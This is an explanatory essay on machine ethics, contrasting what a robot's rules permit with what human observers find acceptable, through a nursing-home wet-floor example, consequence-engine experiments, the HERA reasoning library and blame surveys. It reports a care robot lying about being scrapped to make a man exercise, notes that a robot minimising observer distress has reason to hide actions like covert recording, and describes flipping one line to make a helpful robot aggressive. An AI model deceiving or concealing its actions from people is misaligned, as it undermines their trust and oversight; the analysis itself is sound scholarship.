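# When a robot's permissible action looks wrong: machine ethics and the judgement of human observers

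## Permissible and acceptable: two ways to judge a robot's action

Machine ethics is the field that tries to make machines choose and limit their own actions on ethical grounds, whereas most of the ethics of technology is about how people should use machines. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 49 papers describing 48 such machines, counting software as well as robots. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, it is not clear that a single consistent notion lies behind the term "machine ethics". The weaker versions require so little of a machine that nobody would normally say it has ethics, while the stronger ones require it to be a moral agent in its own right, and no such machine may yet exist.

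People are usually present when a machine follows its ethical rules. They judge its action by what they see and perhaps hear, and their judgement may not match the rules. Roboticists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers have each studied parts of this mismatch, but it has no established theory and no agreed name, so we will call it the gap.

### A wet floor

Suppose a care robot is working in a nursing home corridor. A pipe has leaked round the corner, and the robot's sensors have detected the water. An elderly resident is walking towards the water. The robot rolls into her path and stops, and when she steps left, it moves left too. A visitor at the far end of the corridor can't see the water, only a machine stopping an old woman from going where she wants.

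An action is permissible if, given the facts, a stated set of moral principles or rules does not forbid it. Suppose the home's rules let staff and machines stand in a resident's way for a minute or two to prevent a fall, provided that they do not touch her and that they call a nurse. The robot followed these rules, so its action is permissible. Under different rules that leave any clear-headed adult free to cross any floor she chooses, the same manoeuvre is impermissible. And if the sensors mistook a polished tile for a puddle, the home's own rules did not cover the action, even though the robot's software classed it as permissible. Some laboratory robots calculate permissibility before they move, but their results can be no better than the principles and sensor readings they use.

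The rules have to be stated because there is no neutral standard to use instead. Tolmeijer and colleagues write that whether a picture shows a giraffe is an objective fact, whereas the existence of objective moral values is controversial. They add that even people who believe in such values admit that working out what is permissible is much harder than identifying an animal in a picture.

Observed acceptability is whether people who see or hear of an action judge it to be all right, given what they can perceive. The observer can be a user, a bystander or someone reading a description in an experiment. Researchers measure acceptability by asking observers for their judgement. In *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) had 589 people in the United States each rate 12 of 100 uses of AI on a seven-point scale from completely unacceptable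 to completely acceptable. Participants also ticked which of five qualities they saw in each use: being risky, benefiting someone, being dishonest, being unnatural or reducing accountability. These perceptions predicted average acceptability very accurately.

The study concerns kinds of use, such as letting AI determine criminal sentences, rather than single actions that somebody watches, so it applies to the corridor only by analogy. The analogy is still suggestive, because the benefit of blocking the resident lies round the corner and the visitor sees only an imposing machine and a frail person. Differences between the uses accounted for only about 37% of the variation in individual ratings, so two visitors could well disagree.

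Observers judge largely by social norms, the informal rules that members of a group expect each other to follow, such as making way for old people or letting passengers off the train before getting on. A robot's rules may leave these norms out. Arnold and Scheutz, in *Beyond Moral Dilemmas*, imagine a household robot playing a clapping game with a child. The child makes a mistake and shoves the robot, and a parent angrily yanks the child away. The robot detects that the child is upset, puts a game on its chest screen and beckons the child into its warm lap. An ordinary safety rule would not forbid this, but the parent might feel that the robot has interfered in a family matter.

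Since an action can be permissible or not, and can strike observers as acceptable or not, there are four combinations.

| | Observers find it acceptable | Observers find it unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Permissible | A robot brings a resident the tea she asked for | A robot bars a resident's way to a wet floor that the visitor cannot see |
| Impermissible | A friendly companion robot chats with a resident and, without her consent, sends the recordings to an advertiser | A robot shoves a resident aside to keep to its delivery schedule |

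The blocked corridor and the secret recordings both show the gap between what is permissible and what observers find acceptable. The blocked corridor at least leads to a complaint that somebody can investigate, although the resident may fall if the visitor drags the robot out of the way first. The recordings are probably the worse problem, because everyone in the room is content and so no one is likely to complain.

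### Why the visitor objects

Telling the visitor about the leak might settle the matter, in which case she only lacked a fact. But people fill such gaps themselves. Arnold and Scheutz note that humans draw automatic conclusions from a robot's appearance and treat its motion as a cue to its inner life, such as whether it has a goal. A robot that shifts left each time the resident shifts left can easily come across as stubborn or hostile.

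But the visitor may look at the water round the corner and reply that her aunt has been crossing wet floors for eighty years and can decide for herself. She then has the facts but holds different principles from the ones in the rulebook, so more information about the puddle will not settle the disagreement.

The visitor might also be applying a different standard to robots. One way to test this is to imagine a nurse doing the same thing in the same spot. If she would have thanked the nurse, she objects because a machine did it, not because she is missing a fact or holds a general principle about old people's freedom. Experiments on blame use a similar method, with a human making a choice in one version of a story and a robot making the same choice in another.

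People can have good reasons for holding robots to a separate standard. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the philosopher James Moor distinguishes whether a robot is competent to make a decision from whether it should be the one to make it. A robot might be competent to choose a person's next meal, but she would still be justified in wanting to choose it herself. Moor thinks our values would sometimes lead us to keep a decision from a robot however well it decided. He also thinks we might sometimes prefer a machine, such as after a disaster like Hurricane Katrina, where the human relief effort was dangerously incompetent and a machine might hand out aid more fairly. So a visitor who says "a nurse may do that, a robot may not" could be stating a considered principle about who gets to overrule whom. There is therefore no sharp line between holding different principles and holding robots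 to different standards, and an experiment that finds people treating robots and humans differently doesn't by itself show that those people are mistaken.

### What kind of machine is in the corridor

Moor's article is better known for its classification of machines. An ethical impact agent is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences, intended or not, such as a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations, typically safety, built into its design, such as a cockpit device that warns a pilot when the ground is close. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about a variety of situations, work out what to do, and find a reasonable resolution when its principles conflict. A full ethical agent can do this too, and has consciousness, free will and intentionality (roughly, thoughts that are about something).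 Normal adult humans are the standard example.

Moor wanted researchers to aim for explicit agents, and in 2009 he regarded sophisticated ones as futuristic. Alan Winfield, a roboticist at UWE Bristol, thinks robotics has now reached the explicit category, though only just, and sees a "huge gulf" between explicit and full ethical agents.

A care robot with a fixed reflex to stop anybody nearing a wet patch would be an implicit agent, while one that weighed the danger of a fall against the resident's freedom to walk where she likes would be an explicit agent. The visitor at the far end of the corridor could not tell them apart. The difference shows only if someone asks why the robot acted, because the explicit agent holds a principle that can be part of the answer. Moor prefers this kind of questioning as a test of a robot's ethical competence. One could compare the robot's decisions with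 those of humans, but humans often disagree about ethics, so he thinks it more credible to ask for justifications and see whether they are as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers. This test still depends on an audience, though a better-informed one than the visitor.

It also matters how a machine acquires its ethics. Tolmeijer and colleagues use a scheme that Colin Allen, Iva Smit and Wendell Wallach proposed in 2005. In a top-down approach, designers translate existing moral knowledge, such as a list of duties, into something the machine can apply. This makes its behaviour predictable, but the translation may lose or distort some of that knowledge, because people seldom state it in enough detail for concrete cases. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns from labelled examples, but it may learn the wrong rule or fail on cases unlike those in its training data. Hybrid approaches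 combine the two, and designers then have to work out how to fit the parts together.

The choice between top-down and bottom-up design affects what "permissible" means for a given robot. Top-down designers have a stated set of rules, and anyone can compare the robot's conduct with it. A bottom-up robot that learns from ordinary people's verdicts on described actions is learning what those people find acceptable and using that in place of permissibility. It may well offend fewer visitors, but its judgements will also miss whatever those people failed to notice.

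### Wrong action, blameworthy agent

The visitor could make two kinds of judgement. A wrongness judgement is that an action should not have been done, while a blame judgement is that an agent deserves criticism for what they did. She may think the robot should have let the resident pass but blame nobody, or blame the home's manager. She may even accept the action and still think worse of the agent who did it.

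That last combination sounds odd, but the Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon has helped explain it. In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, he discusses a case from Judith Thomson. A dying patient in great pain wants a drug that will relieve the pain but also kill him. Suppose that giving it is permissible. His doctor dislikes him and gives him the drug, relishing the thought of his death. Her motive is a serious moral fault, but it does not follow that she may not give the drug, or that the patient should have to wait for a doctor with better intentions. Scanlon argues that people easily confuse two uses of moral principles. The principles can guide an agent who is deciding what to do, and people can also use them afterwards to appraise how the agent decided.

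Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, developed this into a distinction between permissibility, meaning and blame. As *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility* (Lillehammer, 2010) explains, an action is permissible if some principle that no one could reasonably reject permits it. Its meaning is the significance, for the agent and others, of the agent's willingness to act for that particular reason. For Scanlon, blame depends on an action's meaning, not its permissibility. To blame someone is to judge that their reasons show attitudes that damage their relations with others, and to change one's own attitude to them accordingly; it requires neither anger nor punishment. For example, a mafioso who occasionally pays for his restaurant meal acts permissibly, because he owes the host only the money, but if he pays purely to show off, the host has no reason to feel respected.

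Lillehammer doubts that an act's meaning can always be separated so cleanly from its permissibility. Imagine that someone tells your friends, in front of you, that the judges of a talent contest threw you out in the first round. It is true, and he says it only to humiliate you. The intention is part of what the act is, and anyone who understands that it was a deliberate humiliation already knows what was wrong with it. Scanlon could answer that the act is wrong because it breaks a more basic rule, such as one against taking advantage of other people's vulnerability. Lillehammer thinks nothing more basic is needed, and he seems to be right about this example. The example does only limited damage to Scanlon's distinction. Standing in a corridor is not an act defined by its motive, so in the wet-floor case we can decide whether the robot was allowed to stand there without asking what it was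 trying to do. The two questions would be harder to separate if a robot mocked a resident.

An action's meaning depends on the agent's reasons for it, and it is doubtful that a care robot acts for reasons in the required sense. Scanlon was not writing about this difficulty. Observers interpret the robot's actions anyway. Moor, borrowing an idea from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, points out that most computer users already explain their machines in terms of beliefs, desires and goals, and that this can be useful without supposing that the machines have any. A visitor who decides that the robot is bullying her aunt has given its action a meaning. She will keep her aunt away from it, which comes close to what Scanlon calls blame, whether or not anything inside the robot corresponds to an intention to bully.

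### Rules about how things look

For Scanlon, what an action conveys to others bears mainly on blame. But in English law and Jewish law, how an act appears is sometimes sufficient reason to undo or forbid it.

The English case began in August 1923, when a motorcyclist named McCarthy collided with a motorcycle and sidecar belonging to a man named Whitworth. Whitworth's solicitors claimed damages, and the police prosecuted McCarthy for dangerous driving. When the local justices withdrew to consider their verdict, the deputy clerk went with them, as was usual, in case they wanted advice on the law. He was a partner in the firm acting for Whitworth. The justices convicted McCarthy and fined him. They later swore that they had not consulted the clerk and that he had scrupulously avoided mentioning the case.

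Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, accepted their word but still quashed the conviction. In *The King v. Sussex Justices* (1924), heard in the King's Bench Division, he held that justice "should manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done", and that the decision depended "not upon what actually was done but upon what might appear to be done". He would have let the conviction stand only if McCarthy or his solicitor had known about the clerk's connection and kept quiet in the hope of an acquittal.

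The parallel with the corridor is imperfect, because suspicion of the clerk did not rest on a misunderstanding. He did hold two incompatible positions, and even a perfectly informed outsider would have had to rely on the word of those present for what happened behind the door. A closer robot equivalent would be a machine that recommends medicines and belongs to a company that sells them. Even if every recommendation were correct, patients could fairly complain about the arrangement.

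Jewish law deals with something closer to the visitor's mistake. *Marit ayin*, literally the appearance to the eye, covers acts that the Torah permits but that the Sages, the rabbis of antiquity, prohibited because they look like transgressions. According to the Steinsaltz Center's *Appearance of Transgression*, these prohibitions are meant to keep onlookers from suspecting an innocent person and from concluding that the forbidden act must be allowed. The classic example is in the Babylonian Talmud, available in translation on Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts. A man whose clothes fall into water on the Sabbath may keep walking in them and later dry them in the sun, but not in public view, since people would suspect him of doing laundry.

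The same page of Talmud tells of an onlooker who saw the whole of an action and still inferred a rule that did not exist. Rav, a leading teacher, once declined to sit on some felt cloths that people had brought outdoors for him by wearing them. The onlooker concluded that Rav thought it forbidden to move the cloths that way on the Sabbath. In fact, Rav used to proclaim that it was permitted. He declined out of deference to two colleagues, so as not to sit higher than they did.

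Rav held that whatever the Sages had prohibited for its appearance was prohibited even in the innermost room, where nobody would see it. The Steinsaltz Center's *Shabbat 64a-b* (2012) explains that he thought exceptions for particular circumstances would undermine the authority of the decrees. The Jerusalem Talmud rejects his view entirely. The Rashba, a medieval commentator, and others suggested a compromise, in which the Sages prohibited an act even in private if an onlooker might suspect something that really is forbidden, like the laundry, but only in public if he might mistakenly think a permitted act is forbidden. This is close to the difference between a visitor who does not know about the puddle and one who has her own ideas about what the rules should be.

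The Talmud also allows such a restriction to be lifted by displaying the missing fact. Jewish law forbids animal blood but not the blood of kosher fish, which can look just like it. Aish's *Meat with Soy Milk and Non-Dairy Products* recounts the Sages' ruling that, because of onlookers, a person should not consume fish blood unless something, such as a few scales, shows where it came from. Almond milk with meat later posed the same problem, since Jewish law forbids eating meat with real milk. The Rema, a sixteenth-century authority whose ruling appears in Sefaria's *Is Kosher Pork Really Impossible?*, told people to place almonds beside the milk to prevent misunderstanding. A yellow sign at the corner of the corridor would likewise show onlookers the fact they are missing about the robot. But the almonds only reassure a diner who already accepts the law about meat and milk and is mistaken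 about what is in the jug. A visitor who thinks that no machine should ever stand in her aunt's way can understand the sign and still object.

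## Robots that calculate whether an action is allowed

In *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), Winfield, Blum and Liu describe a small wheeled robot that protects others much as the care robot protects the resident, by blocking their path. Before the robot moves, a simulator predicts how each possible action would affect it and anyone nearby. The researchers call this mechanism a consequence engine.

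### The consequence engine

In the worked example, a person walks towards a hole in the ground and a robot has four possible moves. The software gives each predicted outcome a danger score from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal). A low-speed collision scores 4.

| Robot's move | Danger to the robot | Danger to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 (falls into the hole) |
| Straight ahead | 10 (falls into the hole) | 10 (falls into the hole) |
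| Ahead and right | 4 (collides with the person) | 4 (collides with the robot) |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 (falls into the hole) |

The robot then chooses its move by a short rule. If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it takes the action that is least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right and bumps into the person, since 4 is less dangerous than 10. Someone who couldn't see the hole would see a robot drive into a pedestrian.

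Winfield describes the engine as a governor that runs alongside the robot's ordinary controller and rules out certain actions. But the experiments did more than veto bad actions. Their purpose, as Dennis and Fisher (2018) point out in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, was to divert the robot from its own task.

Winfield and his co-authors used e-pucks, small mobile robots common in research. The hole was a virtual 60-centimetre square in a small arena, and a second e-puck that could not detect it stood in for the human. A tracking system supplied each robot's position. Every half second, the engine simulated the next ten seconds for about 30 possible moves. When it predicted that the "human" would fall in, the robot left its route and drove towards the other e-puck, whose collision avoidance then turned it away from the hole. The rescue worked in every run.

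They then added a second "human", equally close to the hole and also heading for it. Over 33 runs, the robot saved at least one of the two in about 58%, including both in 9%, and neither in the rest. The engine had no basis for favouring either one, and because it started afresh every half second, the robot could set off towards one and then turn to the other. Winfield (2014), in *on internal models part 2 ethical robot*, posted a run with "really great dithering (or bad, if you're an H-robot)", where the H-robots are the human stand-ins. Most of the successes were luck, because the robot went towards whichever danger it registered first, and that depended on small differences in starting position or timing.

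The team could easily have written a rule for breaking ties, but they left it out on purpose because they thought such a rule needed an ethical basis, not an engineering one. In the failed runs, the robot may well have made a move that its rule allowed at each half second. A bystander would judge the whole run, in which a robot with time to save somebody wandered between two people until both fell, and the bystander's judgement seems better in this case.

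Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, moved the idea to NAO robots, which are humanoids about 60 centimetres tall. They used Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics as a test code: protect humans first, then obey them, then protect yourself. The software turned the distance *d* (in metres) between an agent's predicted final position and the dangerous spot into a safety value between 0 and 1:

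safety = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(*d* − 0.25)))

If an action left the human's safety at 0.75 or below, that value alone determined the action's score. Above 0.75, the score depended on the robot's own safety and on whether it was following orders. The robot switched to the best-scoring action only if that action scored at least 0.2 above the next best, which prevented pointless changes of course.

In the last of four experiments, the "human" ordered the robot to go to one place, then walked towards a different, dangerous place. The robot ignored the order, cut off the "human", and carried out the order once the danger had passed. The code permitted all of this. But someone who had heard the order and didn't know about the danger would have thought the robot was disobeying the "human" and then getting in its way.

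The robot's model of the human assumed that the human walks in a straight line, is less safe nearer the danger, stops within half a metre of the robot and prefers its orders to be followed. The model did not cover how a person might feel about being cut off, or what anyone else might think of it. Vanderelst and Winfield say that a richer model could include emotions, and that a sufficiently detailed model of the human may be the hardest part to build.

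Dennis and Fisher argue that a simulator can predict whether someone will come to harm but is not an effective way to establish risks to free will and autonomy. If a householder smokes at home, they suggest, a home-support robot might check that the person knows the dangers and, if so, leave them to smoke. Similarly, a care robot would tell the resident about the water on the floor and move aside if she understood. This would satisfy the visitor who thinks her aunt is entitled to cross any floor she likes, but the robot would have to find out what the aunt knows and wants, which it cannot learn by predicting her path.

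Some critics say that these machines are not ethical, only safe in a broader sense. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues reply that someone who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole has acted morally, as well as keeping the child safe, because of the intention behind the act. They concede that robots have no intentions, but say that a robot embodies the intentions of its designers. This may be a fair defence of the word "ethical", but it doesn't help the visitor, who has never met the designers. She couldn't ask the robot either. In Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot?* (2015), Winfield calls his machine an "ethical zombie" because it follows hard-coded rules for minimising harm and cannot justify its decisions afterwards.

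### A helpful robot with one line changed

Vanderelst and Winfield (2016), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, asked how much work it would take to make an ethical robot behave unethically. They imagined a person playing a shell game against a swindler, helped by a robot called Walter whose X-ray vision shows which cup hides the ball. In the laboratory version, two large buttons on the floor replaced the cups, and a second NAO robot played the human. Only the assistant knew which button was correct.

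About once a second the assistant considered five actions: do nothing, walk to the left or right button, or point to the left or right button. The software assumed that the "human" would go wherever the assistant pointed. It then scored each predicted outcome with the same S-shaped formula as before, where *d* was now the distance from the wrong button. This gave one value for the human, *q*(human), and one for the robot, *q*(robot). A single line of code determined what the robot did with them:

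- **Helpful:** maximise *q*(human).
- **Competitive:** maximise *q*(robot).
- **Aggressive:** maximise −*q*(human).

The helpful robot pointed to the correct button when the "human" was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise kept still. The competitive robot went to the correct button itself, whatever the "human" was doing, and sometimes blocked its way. The aggressive robot kept still when the "human" was heading for the wrong button, and pointed to the wrong button when the "human" was heading for the correct one.

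Vanderelst and Winfield were interested in how small the change was, but the robots' behaviour is equally informative. A spectator who didn't know which button was correct could not distinguish the helpful robot from the aggressive one. Both stand quietly in some trials and point in others, and people follow the advice of both. The competitive robot, which is programmed only to win, looks rude. So the aggressive robot, the worst of the three, could easily be the most acceptable to watch, at least until the losses mounted up.

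In 2016 Vanderelst and Winfield concluded that preventing misuse would need regulation as well as engineering. In the final version of their paper (2018), they went further and questioned whether it was wise to put ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. A manufacturer might program a robot to misbehave for profit, as Volkswagen did with diesel emissions. A user or technician might choose bad settings. Worst of all, hackers might alter the ethical rules of an entire fleet. They accept that criminals can hack ordinary cars too, but argue that a robot is much easier to turn into a weapon when a few explicit ethical rules control its conduct.

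The experiment doesn't test this last claim, since nobody attempted a break-in, and Vanderelst and Winfield call their result "hardly surprising". In their 2017 article, they had recommended a separate ethical layer partly because people could inspect and verify it independently of the rest of the robot. Keeping the robot's values in one place makes them easier to inspect, but also easier for an attacker to reverse. Whether the benefit outweighs the risk probably depends on whether an inspector or an attacker reaches the code first.

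Winfield wrote in 2018 that he had previously thought the benefits of ethical robots outweighed the risks but was no longer sure, and he has not returned to his earlier view. In *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, a talk at Cranfield University, Winfield (2025) said that there were no real-world ethical robots and probably would be none for some years. He described machine ethics as basic research by a very small community. That community is still active, and *Welcome to FEAR 2026* invited researchers to Manchester in November 2026 for the third workshop on Formal Ethical Agents and Robots (FEAR), on ways of specifying, implementing and validating ethical reasoning.

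### HERA's two tests

The consequence engine has its ethics built into the way it adds up scores. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, separate the description of a situation from the principle used to judge it. HERA, short for Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents, is a software library that can check the same situation against several moral principles in turn. Its designers give three reasons for using several. An action that several principles permit may be acceptable to more people, a robot whose principles conflict can hesitate and ask a human, and different robots can have different moral characters.

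A situation enters HERA as a causal agency model, with four main ingredients:

- the **actions** available, of which the robot performs exactly one, with doing nothing counted as an action;
- the **causes**, a set of true-or-false equations that say which consequences follow from which actions or from other consequences;
- the **intentions**, a list of what the agent means to bring about by each action;
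- the **utilities**, whole numbers that say how good or bad each action and consequence is.

The utilitarian test adds up the utilities of everything that would be true, or false, if the robot took a given option. The option is permissible if and only if no alternative has a higher total. Neither intentions nor the way the good result comes about makes a difference.

The principle of double effect comes from Catholic moral theology. It allows someone to cause harm as a side effect of doing good, but not as a means to it. HERA permits an action under this principle if it meets five conditions:

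1. The action itself is good or neutral (its utility is at least 0).
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a means to a good one.
5. The direct consequences of the action have a total utility above 0.

For the fourth condition, HERA defines "means" using a simple notion of but-for causation. One thing is a but-for cause of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. The software tests this by switching off the first in the model, leaving the other equations unchanged, and checking whether the second still happens.

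Lindner and colleagues apply these tests to an elder-care robot that is trying to get Mr Smith to exercise. The robot falsely tells him that it will be sent to the junkyard if it fails to motivate him, and he starts exercising. The utilitarian test permits the lie because the benefit to his health outweighs the harm of a false belief. The principle of double effect forbids it because the robot uses that harm as a means to get him to exercise.

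The but-for test can also produce a result that would startle a witness. In another of their cases, a boat is sinking under too much weight, and the crew can save three people by throwing the heaviest one overboard. Double effect, as HERA formalises it, permits this. The victim would have drowned with everyone else, so throwing him overboard is not a but-for cause of his death.

Unlike the consequence engine, HERA records which conditions an action meets or breaks, so its demonstration robot, Immanuel, can say that a lie is impermissible because it uses a bad means. If the visitor gets the chance to ask for this reason, she can dispute it.

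### The wet floor in numbers

Here is the corridor as a HERA model, with invented utilities. The robot can block the resident's path or wait. If it blocks her, her path is blocked, which keeps her off the wet floor. If it waits, she walks on and slips. The robot intends only to keep her off the wet floor, and neither action is good or bad in itself.

| | Block her path | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Her path is blocked | −1 | 0 |
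| She stays off the wet floor | +10 | |
| She slips | | −10 |
| Total | +9 | −10 |

The utilitarian test permits blocking, since 9 is more than −10, and forbids waiting.

Under double effect, blocking passes the first condition because the action is neutral. It passes the second and third because the robot intends only her safety, which is good, and the fifth because the total is above 0. But it fails the fourth because having her path blocked is slightly bad and is what keeps her off the water, where she would otherwise have slipped. So double effect forbids the robot to block her, and would forbid it even if the fall were certain to kill her.

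HERA also includes a Pareto principle, which forbids an option only if some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none. It permits both blocking and waiting, because each avoids something bad that the other brings about. The three principles therefore give three different answers in the same situation. She might reach the water before the robot could finish asking a human which principle to follow.

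The same problem with double effect has occurred in a working system. Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a smart home built with Juno, a re-implementation of HERA. They wanted the house to respond to a fire at night by turning on the lights and evacuating everyone. They had given "lights on" a utility of −1, because it uses electricity, and "people are safe" a utility of +10. People needed the lights to see their way out, so a bad consequence was a means to a good one, and the software classified the evacuation as impermissible.

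Dennis and Fisher use the case to argue against the common view that a system is ethically correct if the people affected have reviewed and approved its values. Each line of the model appears reasonable, and many people would have approved it, but an occupant of a dark, burning house would have spotted the mistake immediately. Part of their remedy is for designers to write down scenarios with an obvious right answer, such as always evacuating in a fire, and check that the system gives that answer whatever else is true. Used this way, an ordinary observer's sense that something looks wrong is evidence about the program.

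They now favour moving the −1 from the lights being on, which would be neutral, to a further result, the use of electricity. The same change works for the care robot. "Her path is blocked" gets a utility of 0, and a new consequence, "she is annoyed at being blocked", gets −1. Her annoyance is a side effect, because she would be kept off the water just as well if she didn't mind. All five conditions now hold, and the total is still 9. The events in the corridor are the same, but the robot now treats obstructing an adult as bad only if she minds, rather than as bad in itself. The visitor might care a great deal which of these the robot uses.

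### Can the visitor go into the sum?

The calculation so far uses only actions, causes, the robot's intentions and utilities. The visitor's belief that the robot is bullying her aunt is none of these, so every verdict above would stay the same if she were not in the corridor, or if twenty more people like her were there too.

After a 2019 seminar of 35 researchers at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, Fisher, List and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Ethics and Trust* that discussions had so far given too little attention to the "interactional perspective" of the human in the loop. Lindner and colleagues raise a related worry about their own work, that people may expect different ethical decisions from robots than from humans.

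One reply is that the formalism can count the visitor's distress as a consequence. The designer can add a line, "the visitor is distressed", which is true whenever the robot blocks the resident in silence and the visitor can't see the water. If that line is worth −3, blocking totals 6, which is still higher than −10, so the robot may save the resident.

The extra line matters once the robot has a third option, to block the resident while announcing "wet floor ahead". The announcement spares the visitor her distress, so this option totals 9. Silent blocking then becomes impermissible under the utilitarian test, because a better alternative exists. That seems right, and it supports the reply by showing that ordinary utilitarian accounting can oblige a robot to make itself understood. HERA's version of double effect creates no such obligation, because it never compares an action with its alternatives.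 With the repaired model, it permits both silent and announced blocking.

But treating the visitor's judgement as a quantity of distress has strange results. Suppose the robot can't speak and several visitors are watching, each with a distress of −3. With seven visitors, silent blocking totals −12, so the utilitarian test requires the robot to let the resident fall because people who don't know about the water would be upset. Under double effect, three visitors are enough to rule out blocking, since they bring the total to 0 and it must be above 0. The designer could give each visitor less weight, or count only distress that would remain once the visitor knew the facts. Either might be sensible, but the second requires the robot to know who is mistaken and about what, which a distress score doesn't include.

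It is even less fair to the visitor who knows about the water and objects anyway. She is saying that the −1 for blocking her aunt is far too small and should perhaps be −25, which would make blocking impermissible on the utilitarian test. A designer who enters her objection as −3 for distress treats it as an unpleasant feeling for the robot to weigh, when it is a criticism of the model's numbers.

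A robot built to minimise observers' distress has a reason to hide what it does, because people aren't distressed by what they don't notice. If a companion robot secretly sends a resident's conversations to an advertiser, the calculation counts no distress while she is unaware, but telling her would add some. The designer can assign a large negative utility to recording without consent, but that penalty comes from a principle about privacy, not from anyone's reaction.

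Lindner and colleagues describe how HERA can also let a robot learn what is good from people's praise and disapproval. In their example, the robot initially gives equal probability to good and bad, both for baking people a cake and for killing three people. It assumes that people praise a good thing with probability 0.8 and a bad thing with probability 0.2, and that the reverse holds for disapproval. After one person praises a cake and another condemns a death, the robot gives a probability of 0.8 to cakes being good and 0.8 to deaths being bad.

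This treats observers' reactions as evidence about morality, which is more respectful than treating them as a nuisance, but it assumes that observers know what they are reacting to. For example, the care robot might start out 50% confident that blocking a resident to keep her off a wet floor is bad. One scolding from a visitor who doesn't know about the water would raise that to 80%, and a second from another such visitor would raise it to about 94%. The robot would learn not to prevent falls because the visitors mistook its action for bullying.

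To avoid this mistake, the robot would need to estimate what each observer can see and concludes from it. Some motion planners make a simple version of this estimate. *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots* (Scheutz, Malle and Briggs, 2015) proposes another approach, in which the robot tries to foresee and avoid norm violations. If it can't avoid one, it must be able to justify its action when blamed. The robot would then have to answer the visitor's objection, and for that it would also need some record of its decision.

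The original HERA models also don't represent people separately. They can represent that someone is harmed and someone benefits, but not whether it is the same person, which matters a good deal when a robot blocks a woman for her own sake. *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (2018) extends the models so that the software can check whether an action treats a named individual as a means or as an end. The extended model can therefore represent the resident as an individual. It would represent the visitor only if the action affected her, and even then it would not include her judgement of the action.

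### Asking people what a robot may do

Two surveys give some idea of how the verdicts of formal principles compare with what people accept. In *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots*, Wächter and Lindner (2018) had 30 students individually listen to Immanuel, here a talking head that an experimenter secretly controlled, tell four stories about robot "colleagues" facing dilemmas. The students rated how much blame each colleague deserved.

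In one story, a shopping robot has been told to put the change in an orphanage's donation box. A cashier gives it €10 too much, which he will have to cover himself. Median blame was 70 out of 100 when the robot donated the extra money and 0 when it gave the money back. In another, a childcare robot can let a ten-year-old watch a film that the parent has forbidden. Median blame was 80 when the robot allowed the film and 0 when it refused. There was no reliable difference in blame between the choices in the other two stories, which involved the lie to the elderly man and a runaway train.

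Wächter and Lindner added up the medians for the choices they thought a utilitarian robot would make and got 215, out of a possible 235. The total for a robot following familiar rules, such as not lying and respecting parents, was 60. They suggest that companion robots should use rules or ranked values instead of utilitarian calculations.

The blame for the individual choices is striking, but the totals make the conclusion about utilitarianism look stronger than it is. The researchers decided what a utilitarian would do, and they admit that moving €10 from a cashier to an orphanage might produce no net gain. Their utilitarian babysitter counts the child's pleasure in the film but apparently gives no weight to the parent's trust. A different modeller could have assigned that trust a large utility and got the answer that 28 of the 30 students preferred. As with the smart home, it is hard to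 tell whether people are rejecting the principle or the numbers used to apply it.

Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, surveyed lay people and ethics experts about deception in two scenarios. In one, an older adult is learning to sort pills, where mistakes can be fatal. In the other, a child is playing the board game Connect Four, and the deception is losing on purpose or letting the child cheat. They collected 100 valid responses from lay people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and 22 from experts. Lay people gave their own opinion, while the experts said what each of five theories (utilitarianism, Kantian ethics, social justice theory, the ethics of care and virtue ethics) would imply and could answer "uncertain".

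When the adult and the child had each made a single mistake and were frustrated, the experts' answers differed significantly between the scenarios only under the ethics of care (p = 0.03), with deception more acceptable in the game. The difference in lay people's answers fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). In a second version, the adult had got half the pills wrong and the child had lost five games in a row. Lay people were now clearly stricter about deceiving the adult (p < 0.0001), and so were the experts under every theory except social justice.

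The survey suggests that lay people, and experts applying most of the theories, are more cautious about deception when the stakes are high and the person is struggling. It does not show that the two groups agree on how much deception is acceptable, because the tests compared pills with games within each set of answers, not lay people with experts. Both groups could be stricter about pills and still disagree widely about how much deception to allow. The expert sample was also small, and the analysis dropped the "uncertain" answers, which made up 22% for the pills and 38% for the game, so the lack of a significant result for social justice theory may only reflect a shortage of data.

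Winfield, Michael and colleagues report that Michael and Susan Anderson, two pioneers of machine ethics, asked five ethicists whether they agreed with the decisions of the Andersons' system, GenEth. Agreement ranged from 75% to 100%, depending on the subject. The most contested subject was whether a health worker or robot should accept a patient's decision about treatment as final or try to change the patient's mind. This is close to the question in the corridor, and the ethicists were divided on it even though they had all the facts.

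Chen and colleagues intend their results to help develop a robot that can switch between ethical frameworks and behave in ways people consider acceptable. Their respondents knew about the deception from the questionnaire, but the people in the scenarios don't. The older adult at the pill tray would know only that the session was going pleasantly, and if asked, she would very likely say the robot was behaving well.

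## The runaway mine train: the same choice by a human and a robot

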